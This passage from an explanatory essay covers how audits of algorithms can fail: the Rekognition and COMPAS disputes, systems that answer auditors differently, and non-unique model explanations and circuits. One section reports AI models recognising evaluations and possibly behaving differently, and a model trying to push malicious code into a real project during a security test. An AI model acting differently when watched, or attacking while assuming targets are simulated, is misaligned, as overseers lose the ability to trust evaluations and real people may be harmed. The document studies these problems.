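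Amazon rejected the findings about its product, Rekognition. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, said the researchers had tested the wrong function. They had tested facial analysis, which labels features such as a smile or a person's gender, rather than facial recognition, which looks for a match between faces and is what police use to identify someone. Wood also complained that the paper did not give its confidence threshold, the score below which a user discards an answer. Amazon recommended 99% for police identification.

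His third objection was that the researchers had used a version from before a major update in November. Amazon had tested the new version on more than 12,000 photographs of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in how accurately it classified gender. ITIF, a technology think tank, took Amazon's side in its *Note to Press* (2019) and accused the press of confusing facial analysis with facial recognition.

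The choice of confidence threshold can greatly change an error rate. IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up audit had found 16.97%. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, whereas the researchers counted the program's more likely answer, whatever its score.

Buolamwini answered Amazon in a post, which Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises. She said that people often leave software on its default settings, that a program can report high confidence in a wrong answer, and that some customers still use old versions. She asked how many had moved to the new version. She pointed out that Amazon hadn't given enough information about its test photographs for anyone to assess the result. To the charge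 that the audit tested the wrong function, she replied that police can use gender to narrow a search. She later told Congress that facial recognition is one of a family of facial analysis tasks, and that all of them need oversight (Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*).

Amazon was right that an error rate for guessing gender isn't an error rate for identifying suspects. The US standards agency NIST later tested 189 face-matching programs and found that false matches could be 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. These results suggest the researchers were right to worry about matching too, but they don't measure Rekognition's error rate in police use.

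Amazon fared worse in the argument about thresholds. Gizmodo asked the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the only police client Amazon had acknowledged, whether it followed Amazon's advice to use a 99% threshold. A spokesperson replied, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." Amazon then said that police who ignored its recommendation were not using Rekognition irresponsibly.

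Amazon's own advice had also varied. According to *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group POGO, a company blog post had shown police use with a threshold of 85%, and in July 2018 Amazon recommended first 95% and then 99% on the same day. The software's default for matching faces was 80%, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. Someone testing Rekognition's matching under normal conditions could therefore have defended 80%, 85%, 95%, 99% or no threshold at all.

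Amazon took normal use to mean what its documentation recommended, while the researchers thought a test should cover what customers actually did. The two sides disagreed about which queries and settings should count, so more queries could not have settled the dispute. The same problem arises in newer audits of image generators, such as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), where someone has to decide which prompts are neutral.

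The original test is no longer easy to repeat. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that European privacy law now protects many of the photographs, so the group has stopped supplying them and released the programs' recorded answers instead. Other researchers can use those answers to check the arithmetic, but they can't get the photographs from the group to test a current system.

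### Systems that recognise the auditor

A black-box audit also depends on the system treating the auditor like anyone else. Volkswagen's engine software behaved differently during emissions tests, and a lender could similarly treat an auditor's applications differently if it could identify them.

Suppose the lender uses a biased system *A* for its customers and a fair system *B* for any query it recognises as part of an audit. The auditor sees only *B*(*x*). An honest lender that used *B* for everybody would return the same answers, so the auditor cannot tell the two lenders apart, however many queries it sends. It needs other evidence about what customers receive.

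Even a little evidence of this kind can help. In the earlier example, the lender could hide the 6-point gap by changing 30 of its 500 answers to women from no to yes. Suppose the auditor has secretly learned, perhaps from volunteers, what the lender tells real customers with 50 of those 500 profiles. If the lender picks its 30 false answers at random, there is about a 96% chance that at least one falls among the 50. If the lender knows which 50 the auditor can check, it can reduce that chance to zero by answering those truthfully and lying about others. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalises this use of auditors' existing knowledge to guard against manipulated answers.

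The same paper describes research on a way to cheat without changing any answers. A company that publishes a sample of its decisions as proof of fairness can choose which ones to include. The lender above could publish all 500 decisions about women but only 400 of the 500 about men, leaving out 54 approvals and 46 refusals. The published approval rate would then be 24% for both groups, although every published decision was real.

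*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists several other defences. An auditor can compare the platform's answers with a second, independent source, or hide the real test queries in a larger set so that the platform doesn't know which ones matter. Cryptographic proofs, like those in *Accountable Algorithms*, can replace queries. These methods generally assume that the auditor is honest, but the paper is about an auditor who secretly works with the platform. A proof that an auditor calculated correctly does not show that the auditor used the model's real answers. The paper therefore has auditors report over many rounds, so that the honest ones can check each new report against past reports.

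Selective answers mainly cast doubt on audits that find nothing wrong, because a lender has an obvious reason to fake equal treatment and little reason to fake discrimination. The auditor who found the 6-point gap can therefore worry less about selective answers than one who found no gap.

### AI models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently in a test even if its developer didn't program it to. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Current models often consider that they may be in a test, and in the institute's testing a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so nearly every time.

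A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would have otherwise. Anthropic used a stricter measure, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

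In a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models noticed the test, either of which would fit the results.

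Bad behaviour in a test is also open to interpretation, since a model might attack only because it has concluded that nobody real will be hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

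An evaluator can measure how awareness of being tested affects a model by giving it the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing what it does. If the model behaves the same way in both versions, that awareness matters less. But the comparison works only if the second version seems like ordinary use to the model, and such a version will be harder to build as models get better at detecting tests.

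## Outcome statistics and the COMPAS dispute

Someone who can't send test inputs to a system may still be able to find out how its past predictions turned out. They can look up what happened to each person the system scored and compare how often the scores were wrong in different groups. The scores were produced before the study was planned, so the system can't have behaved differently because a researcher was testing it.

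The best-known study of this kind concerns COMPAS, a reoffending score sold by Northpointe (now equivant). In 2016 ProPublica and Northpointe examined the same records from one Florida county and disagreed about whether the score was biased against Black defendants, though the main figures on both sides were correct.

### Three rates from one set of records

Suppose a score rates 100 defendants as high or low risk. Of the 40 who later reoffend, it rated 30 high and 10 low. Of the 60 who don't, it rated 20 high and 40 low.

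The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who received a high rating, here 20 out of 60, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who received a low rating, 10 out of 40, or 25%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with high ratings who reoffended, 30 out of 50, or 60%.

The 20 people with mistaken high ratings make up a third of those who stayed out of trouble and 40% of those with high ratings. A defendant who doesn't intend to reoffend will probably care more about the first figure, while a judge looking at a high rating will want to know the second.

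### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and the software gives them a score from 1 to 10. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 from the pretrial stage. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, with errors in about 4% of a sample of 400. They counted defendants as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. The journalists had two full years of records for 7,214 people, and they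 classed both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

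Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which presented these results to the public, described the software as "biased against blacks".

Northpointe argued in a critique that a score is fair if higher ratings mean the same risk in each group, and that COMPAS came close to this, since police rearrested 63% of Black defendants with higher scores and 59% of white ones. Other researchers defended COMPAS with a related test called calibration, which requires people with the same score to be equally likely to reoffend whatever their group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova checked both claims on ProPublica's data in *Fair prediction with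 disparate impact* (2017). She found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and that the share of higher-scoring defendants who reoffended (the PPV) was about equal for the two groups at the cut-offs people had proposed.

Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied that, according to Northpointe's user guide, supervision agencies were more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. When ProPublica counted only high scores as higher risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the relative gap between them grew.

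Another part of ProPublica's reply was mistaken. Northpointe had accused the journalists of ignoring the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. ProPublica answered with likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score raises the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. The larger ratio for white defendants did not make up for their lower starting odds of a new arrest, which were about 0.65 to 1, compared with 1.06 to 1 for Black defendants. Multiplying by the ratios gives odds of 1.45 to 1 for white defendants and about 1.7 to 1 for Black defendants.

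### Why both sides' figures were correct

Chouldechova showed that the three rates and the base rate depend on one another. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. This is true of any score and any group, because it only rearranges the definitions.

Suppose the score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, half the people reoffend. The score gives a high rating to 60% of these 500 reoffenders, or 300 people. Because the PPV is 0.6, these 300 are 60% of everyone with a high rating, so 500 people have high ratings and 200 of them do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 200 out of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40%.

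In the other group, only 300 of 1,000 people reoffend. The score rates 300 people as high risk, of whom 180 reoffend and 120 do not. The false positive rate is therefore 120 out of the 700 people who do not reoffend, or about 17%. A high rating is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one in the group with the higher base rate.

The Broward figures fit the same equation. It gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or about 45%, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or about 23%, for white defendants. Unequal base rates don't require a gap of exactly this size, since COMPAS also had different false negative rates for the two groups. But if both groups had had the overall false negative rate of 37% and a PPV of 0.6, the false positive rates would still have been about 44% and 27%.

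Northpointe could have tried to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants while keeping the PPV equal, but by Chouldechova's calculation the score would then have missed around 70% of Black reoffenders. It could instead have given up equal PPV, for instance by using a different cut-off for each race. Chouldechova thought this might be better in some cases, though a higher rating would then mean a different level of risk for a Black defendant than for a white one. The company could have avoided this choice only if the score made no mistakes or the groups had equal base rates.

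### What more records cannot decide

Another 100,000 records would make the estimates of all these rates more precise, but would not show which rates ought to be equal. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A single test application could decide between the two lending rules, but no defendant's case could decide between ProPublica's and Northpointe's ideas of fairness, because they make no conflicting predictions.

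How courts use a score can still affect the argument. Suppose a court held everyone with a higher score for 12 months and released everyone else. Among people who would not have been rearrested anyway, Black defendants would spend an average of 5.4 months in jail and white defendants 2.8. That is a strong reason to care about false positives. If a higher score instead brought a place on a job training scheme, the same gap would mean that a larger share of the Black defendants in this group got a place. Even in the detention case, someone could accept these figures and still think it worse for a judge to use a score whose meaning changes with the defendant's race.

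### Arrests and crimes

Both sides used new arrests as a measurable proxy for new crimes, but police don't catch most offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put clearance rates at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had therefore probably committed another crime without being arrested for it.

This matters more if police catch a larger share of offenders in some groups than in others. Suppose a score treats two groups of 1,000 people identically. In each group, 400 people reoffend, and the score rates 240 of them high-risk, along with 120 of the 600 who don't. The true false positive rate is 20% in both groups, and the true PPV is 67%. Now suppose police catch three-quarters of reoffenders in one group and half in the other, regardless of their scores.

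| | Police catch three-quarters | Police catch half |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 300 | 200 |
| False positive rate in the records | 26% | 30% |
| PPV in the records | 50% | 33% |

A researcher with only the arrest records would wrongly conclude that the groups had different base rates and that the score was harder on the group that police watched less. More arrest records from the same police would lead to the same mistake. To discover the error, the researcher would need other evidence of who had committed crimes, such as a survey in which people reported their own offences.

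In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone and the information systems researcher Warut Khern-am-nuai dispute a claim that critics of fairness rules often make, that making a score fairer reduces its accuracy and therefore public safety. They reply that the critics measure accuracy against arrests. If arrests are biased, an adjusted score may predict arrests less well without predicting crime any worse. This is a good objection to treating the loss as proven. But it's hard to show that the adjusted score would be better because, as they acknowledge, reliable data exist only on who gets arrested.

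The results also depend on the length of the follow-up. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) reanalysed the Broward data to see how soon after release people were rearrested. They found no detectable difference in the early months between Black and white defendants in the same COMPAS risk category. After about nine months, a difference appeared among people with low scores, and it remained when they compared only people with the same score from 1 to 10.

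ProPublica's counts also show that within two years, police had rearrested 35% of the Black defendants with low scores and 29% of the white ones. Northpointe's claim about equal risk therefore holds less well for low scores than for higher ones, and a study that stopped after six months might have missed the difference. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support may explain it. Heavier policing of Black defendants would produce the same pattern in arrest records.

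These weaknesses also affect research on fairer prediction, because computer scientists who invent a method for making predictions fairer commonly test it on the COMPAS data. They do so because earlier papers did, a habit *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) criticises. A method that does well on this benchmark has equalised predictions of arrest among people whom Broward County chose to score.

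### Choosing the groups

The comparison also depends on the choice to divide defendants by race. Northpointe's defence is weaker if one divides them by sex. According to ProPublica, 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. COMPAS therefore failed Northpointe's own test, because a high score did not mean the same risk for women as for men. The company offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

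Nobody can equalise every rate across every grouping of defendants, so somebody has to choose which groups matter. There are good reasons to choose race, but they come from American history rather than from the table of errors.

### From a disparity to the formula

A gap in error rates depends on both the score and the people it was used on, so it doesn't show how the formula produced the gap, or even that the formula contains anything unusual. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) found that a model using only a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Younger people are more likely to be rearrested, and the Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger.

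ProPublica had tried to rule out explanations of this kind with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This result seems to be evidence that the formula penalised race or a close proxy for it.

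Rudin and colleagues argued that the regression had misjudged how the hidden formula used age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the violent reoffending score in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. The researchers checked this equation against the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history, whose scores should have depended on little besides age. If the equation were right, these lowest scores would have formed a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a curve. The researchers estimated that the violence score fell almost eight times as fast before about age 22 as after about age 48.

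ProPublica's regression used only three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. An 18-year-old and a 24-year-old were in the same group, although COMPAS apparently gave them quite different scores. If the Black defendants within an age group were younger than the white ones, an effect of age could appear in the regression as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each score and tried to predict the remainder with and without the defendant's race. Including race barely improved the predictions. They concluded that COMPAS had "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

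Their reconstruction itself assumes that for most ages the data include somebody with the lowest possible value on every other input. They could check this for criminal history, but they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that feed into the scores. Only the designers could say whether the reconstruction was right.

ProPublica's critics also made a mistake. In the first version of their paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrote that the journalists had assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica had used three age groups, as the published version states. Anyone could check this because ProPublica had published its data and code.

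Northpointe's response appears in a rejoinder by the same researchers, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Two company representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, said the critics had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a full technical account. They said the guide was for practitioners and did not cover how the model transformed its variables. Rudin and colleagues replied, "It is an equation!" They took the response as a sign that they had been right about age, and it is hard to see why Northpointe would mention transformations if the printed equation were exact.

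On other points, the company corrected outside researchers. Rudin and colleagues were surprised that the scores depended so little on criminal history. Northpointe explained that the model counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, the relationship was somewhat clearer. In 2018, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* had objected to another group's description of the risk model as using 137 inputs. Most of those 137 items concern what help a defendant needs, and the risk model doesn't use them.

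Northpointe added that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues answered that the people being scored did not have this access, such as the defendant who challenged COMPAS in State v. Loomis.

Whether race itself raises COMPAS scores is still an open question. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reanalyzed the ProPublica data using methods designed to separate causation from correlation. One method matches each Black defendant with similar defendants of other races and discards people who have no good match. Another makes the groups comparable by giving more weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their group. They found that Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method, than those of other defendants with the same recorded characteristics. They conclude that race causes higher scores.

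That conclusion holds only if the matched people were also alike in whatever the records leave out. COMPAS uses answers about work and drug use that Rudin and colleagues could not find in the public data, and two people who match on every recorded characteristic may have answered those questions differently. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also say that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data. Their finding applies to the models they trained themselves on ProPublica's file, which covers defendants COMPAS had already scored rather than the people whose records Northpointe used to build it.

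A researcher who had the missing questionnaire answers could test whether they account for the difference in scores. Suppose they do, and Black defendants score higher partly because more of them report trouble finding a job that pays above the minimum wage, which the questionnaire asks about. Northpointe could then say that its formula never considers race, and a defendant could reply that the formula counts the effects of discrimination against him.

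## Explanations computed from the model

The researchers who studied COMPAS had to work out its formula from its scores. Someone who has the model can run it on any input and compute an explanation of a particular decision. This is called a post-hoc explanation, because a separate procedure produces it after the model has decided. Shapley attributions divide a score among the inputs, and counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed the decision. With neural networks, researchers also look for circuits, the internal connections that carry out a particular behaviour. Two competent people can apply any of these methods correctly to the same model and get different explanations.

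### Dividing a score among the inputs

Suppose a lender's model adds 10 points to an applicant's risk score if she earns less than 20,000 a year and also lives in a certain postcode. Neither fact adds anything by itself. If *x*₁ is 1 for a low income and *x*₂ is 1 for the postcode, then

f(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 10 · *x*₁ · *x*₂

An applicant at the point (1,1), with a low income and an address in the postcode, gets 10 points. She wants to know how much of this comes from her income and how much from her address.

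The Shapley value was devised in game theory to divide a cost among people who share a service. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out several ways to apply it to models. The simplest starts with a baseline, a reference applicant to compare the real one with. The analyst changes the baseline's inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values and records how much the score moves at each step. Because the movements depend on the order of the changes, the analyst does this for every possible order and averages the results. The share of input *i* is

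φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *n* is the number of inputs. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

With a baseline of (0,0), a well-paid person who lives elsewhere, the result depends on the order of the changes. If the analyst changes income first, the score stays at 0, and changing the postcode then raises it to 10, so the postcode gets all 10 points. In the other order, income gets all 10. Averaging the two orders gives each 5 points, but other baselines give different results.

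| Baseline | Share for income | Share for postcode |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0): well paid, lives elsewhere | 5 | 5 |
| (1,0): low paid, lives elsewhere | 0 | 10 |
| (0,1): well paid, lives in the postcode | 10 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. The applicant differs from a low-paid person elsewhere only in her address, so the address accounts for the whole difference between them. The explanation depends on the baseline, so the lender could truthfully tell her that her income accounted for all 10 points, half of them or none.

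People often defend Shapley attributions with a theorem that this is the only method that has all of a certain set of desirable properties, such as shares that add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. But the theorem applies only once somebody has defined v(S), the value assigned to a set of features S. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that there are so many ways to define it that the uniqueness result is "meaningless".

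Many programs compare an applicant with a set of past records instead of a single baseline, and this can hide the difference between the two lending rules. Suppose the postcode rule gives everyone it declines a score of 10 and everyone else a score of 0. In the lender's 1,000 records, the 200 low earners are also the 200 residents of the postcode. The average past score is therefore 2, so the shares for a declined applicant must add up to 8.

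An analyst can fill in the inputs outside S with values from the records, even if no real person had the resulting combination. Income then gets 0 points and postcode gets 8, which describes the rule well. The analyst can instead define v(S) as the average score of past applicants who match this one on the inputs in S. Every past low earner lived in the postcode, so matching on income alone raises the average from 2 to 10. This version gives income and postcode 4 points each, although the model doesn't use income. The result is the same for the income rule, so an analyst who had the whole model but used only this method still couldn't tell the two rules apart. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model that predicts the progress of diabetes, where this version gave a share to all seven of the inputs, out of ten, that the model didn't use.

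Computing the shares exactly is also slow. With 20 inputs, each share requires 524,288 sets of the other inputs, so software usually estimates the shares from samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP, a widely used program for Shapley attributions, on the same model and the same person. In one lending example, the first run's top three reasons for a refusal were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. The second run's were savings, the current account and credit history. The model's confidence in the refusal was high both times.

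Each run compared the applicant with 100 background records, the sample size that SHAP's tutorials commonly use. Grouping similar records made the runs more consistent, but the resulting explanations could be far from those based on the full training data. An explanation can therefore be stable because the program makes the same approximation every time.

Quality scores may not reveal the problem either. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks trained on physics problems, reports that changing the baseline barely affected a standard measure of faithfulness to the model but made the explanations look very different. It advises reporting the baseline with every attribution.

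### Changes that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation has the form "you would have got the loan if you had earned 5,000 more". To produce one, the lender decides which inputs may change and how to measure the distance between two applicants. A program then searches for the nearest applicant who would get the opposite decision, and the lender reports the difference.

If the 10 risk points led to a refusal, an applicant who earns 15,000 could have got the loan by earning 5,000 more or by living elsewhere. Which change is smaller depends on how much income counts as equal to a change of address, which the model does not determine.

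This kind of explanation gives the applicant something to act on and test. If she gets a raise and applies again, she will find out whether the lender's statement was true, provided the lender hasn't changed the model. That condition matters because a different model may require different changes. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) generated counterfactuals for a typical person in German Credit, a public set of loan records, using two models that had made the same decision about this person. Fewer than half of the changes that would have reversed one model's decision also reversed the other's.

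They also found that a single person in these data had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. Each described a change that would have altered the decision, so a lender could send whichever one it preferred.

### What an explanation is supposed to be

The inventors of these methods also had different ideas of what they were looking for. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the papers that introduced well-known methods assumed that an explanation exists apart from the people who want one, and how they supposed anyone could come to know it. Four of the methods work in a similar way, passing a signal backwards through a network to mark the parts of an image that mattered.

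| Method | What its original paper assumes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | An explanation exists, and calculus gives it in full | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM | An explanation exists, and success at locating objects is evidence of having found it | Contemporary realist |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | An explanation is a division of the output among the pixels, and people can judge it by eye | Interpretive |
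| Integrated Gradients | An image can be explained only in comparison with a baseline image | Postmodern |

In the story of the network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, an accurate explanation would have highlighted the sky. People who judged explanations by eye, or by whether they located the tank, would have preferred one that highlighted the tank. Their test would have measured agreement with what people expected the network to do.

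The philosophical labels are less convincing. Mattioli and colleagues call Integrated Gradients postmodern because it explains a prediction only relative to a baseline. But comparisons can be objective. York is north of London whoever is looking, and anyone who uses the baseline (0,0) in the lending example will get shares of 5 and 5. SHAP also compares an input with reference data, and counterfactuals compare two inputs, yet they class both as realist. They also move DeepLIFT from postmodern to realist when it runs as part of SHAP, because SHAP takes its references from the training data. That is a better reason for choosing a baseline, but it is hard to see why it would change whether explanations exist. They accept that the boundaries are unclear and that later work may justify a method on grounds other than those its inventors gave.

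Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined. Bordt and colleagues say that there is generally no unique true reason for a complicated model's decision. The two positions are compatible, because several accounts may fit a model while others don't. For example, the lender can defend three different divisions of the 10 points between income and postcode, but it would be wrong to blame the applicant's age.

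### Explanations from an opponent

If several accounts fit a decision, it matters who chooses between them. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model want to know what is wrong with it, so they can try several methods and learn something from each. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the customer may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to choose one that gives her little to challenge. If most residents of her postcode belong to one ethnic group, the bank would rather cite her income than her postcode.

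The bank can influence the explanation through the method, the method's settings, the model and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues show how much these choices matter. They applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person and got different answers about which input mattered most. On medical data, two models made the same prediction for 94% of patients, but even for those patients, their Shapley attributions could be quite different. In an artificial example with two groups of people, replacing reference data from one group with data from both moved almost all the credit from one input to another.

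A customer would struggle to notice any of this. In one test, the researchers trained one model to diagnose breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels, so that it had nothing real to learn. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

So far the bank has only made choices it could defend, but a dishonest bank could go further. Many explanation methods run the model on invented people. The bank could change the model's answers for combinations of inputs that no customer has, which would alter the explanations without affecting any real decision.

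Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. To check whether the explanations reflect the model, she must be able to query it, and if she can do that, she can test it for discrimination directly.

They are right that the bank has too much discretion, but calling its explanations "useless" is too strong. A model with 20 inputs allows far more comparisons than an examiner can make, and an attribution that gives some weight to the postcode can help her decide where to start. A counterfactual is a specific claim that she can check with one query. A regulator could prescribe the method and the baseline, though the bank would still choose the model. The refused customer usually has neither an examiner's access nor a prescribed method, so the objection holds almost fully for her, even where the law entitles her to an explanation.

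### Finding a circuit

A language model doesn't have a short list of inputs such as income and postcode, so researchers often study its internal parts. Much of this work is on how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, performs a simple task called indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 blocks called MLPs, which process the information at each word.

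*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for a circuit in three steps. Researchers represent the model as a graph of components and connections, collect examples of a task, and look for a small part of the graph that accounts for the model's performance on it.

The last step usually relies on activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. The researchers first run it on the original sentence and save all its internal values. They then run it on an altered sentence that lacks the clue, such as one in which Sam gives the drink. In the third run, they use one of the two sentences but replace a single component's value with its value from the run on the other sentence.

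For example, the model might score "Anna" 4 points above "Tom" on the original sentence and score them equally on the altered one. If restoring one attention head's original value raises the gap from 0 to 1, that head recovers a quarter of the original gap. The researchers can also put altered values into the original run to see which components the result depends on. An automated search removes the connections that affect the result least until it reaches a chosen threshold, and the remaining connections form the circuit.

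When researchers test neurons by replacing their values, the replacement value has the same role as the baseline in a Shapley attribution. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked out 12 neurons in a small model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the original 12 their values from questions about other capitals hardly changed the answer, because they had nearly the same values for every question. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried anything specific to one capital, such as Paris.

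### More than one circuit for a task

A lending network might have two internal units that each detect the postcode, and an output that declines the applicant if either unit is active. The path through either unit alone reproduces every decision, so disabling one unit changes no decisions. A researcher who stopped after finding the first path would have a circuit that reproduces the network's decisions, but would wrongly believe that the decisions depend on that path alone.

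In 2025 Méloux and colleagues showed that this happens in trained networks, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Méloux's team found several different circuits that could all satisfy the field's usual criteria. A single circuit could also have more than one interpretation, so researchers who agreed on which connections mattered could still disagree about what those connections computed.

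Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for one circuit and then for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Each circuit, when run alone, got every example of the name task right and used less than 4% of the model's connections. Together the circuits contained 2,351 different connections, of which they shared only 96. Chen and colleagues still regard such circuits as meaningful, but think nobody should present one as *the* mechanism behind a task.

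The same thing can happen inside a single group of neurons. Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Altering 12 neurons often made a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar", while altering random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28 cases where altering the group of 12 reversed the model's preference, the group contained two separate subsets that would each have reversed it alone.

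An engineer who wants to change a model's answer needs to find only one set of neurons that works, but an investigator who has to say what caused the answer also has to look for other sets.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare.

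### Would two analysts file the same report?

European law requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and a circuit might seem good evidence of that logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether competent analysts studying the same model with the same tool would file compatible statements.

The study used GPT-2 small and the name task, and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

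- how to score the connections
- what to put in place of a disabled part
- how to alter the sentences
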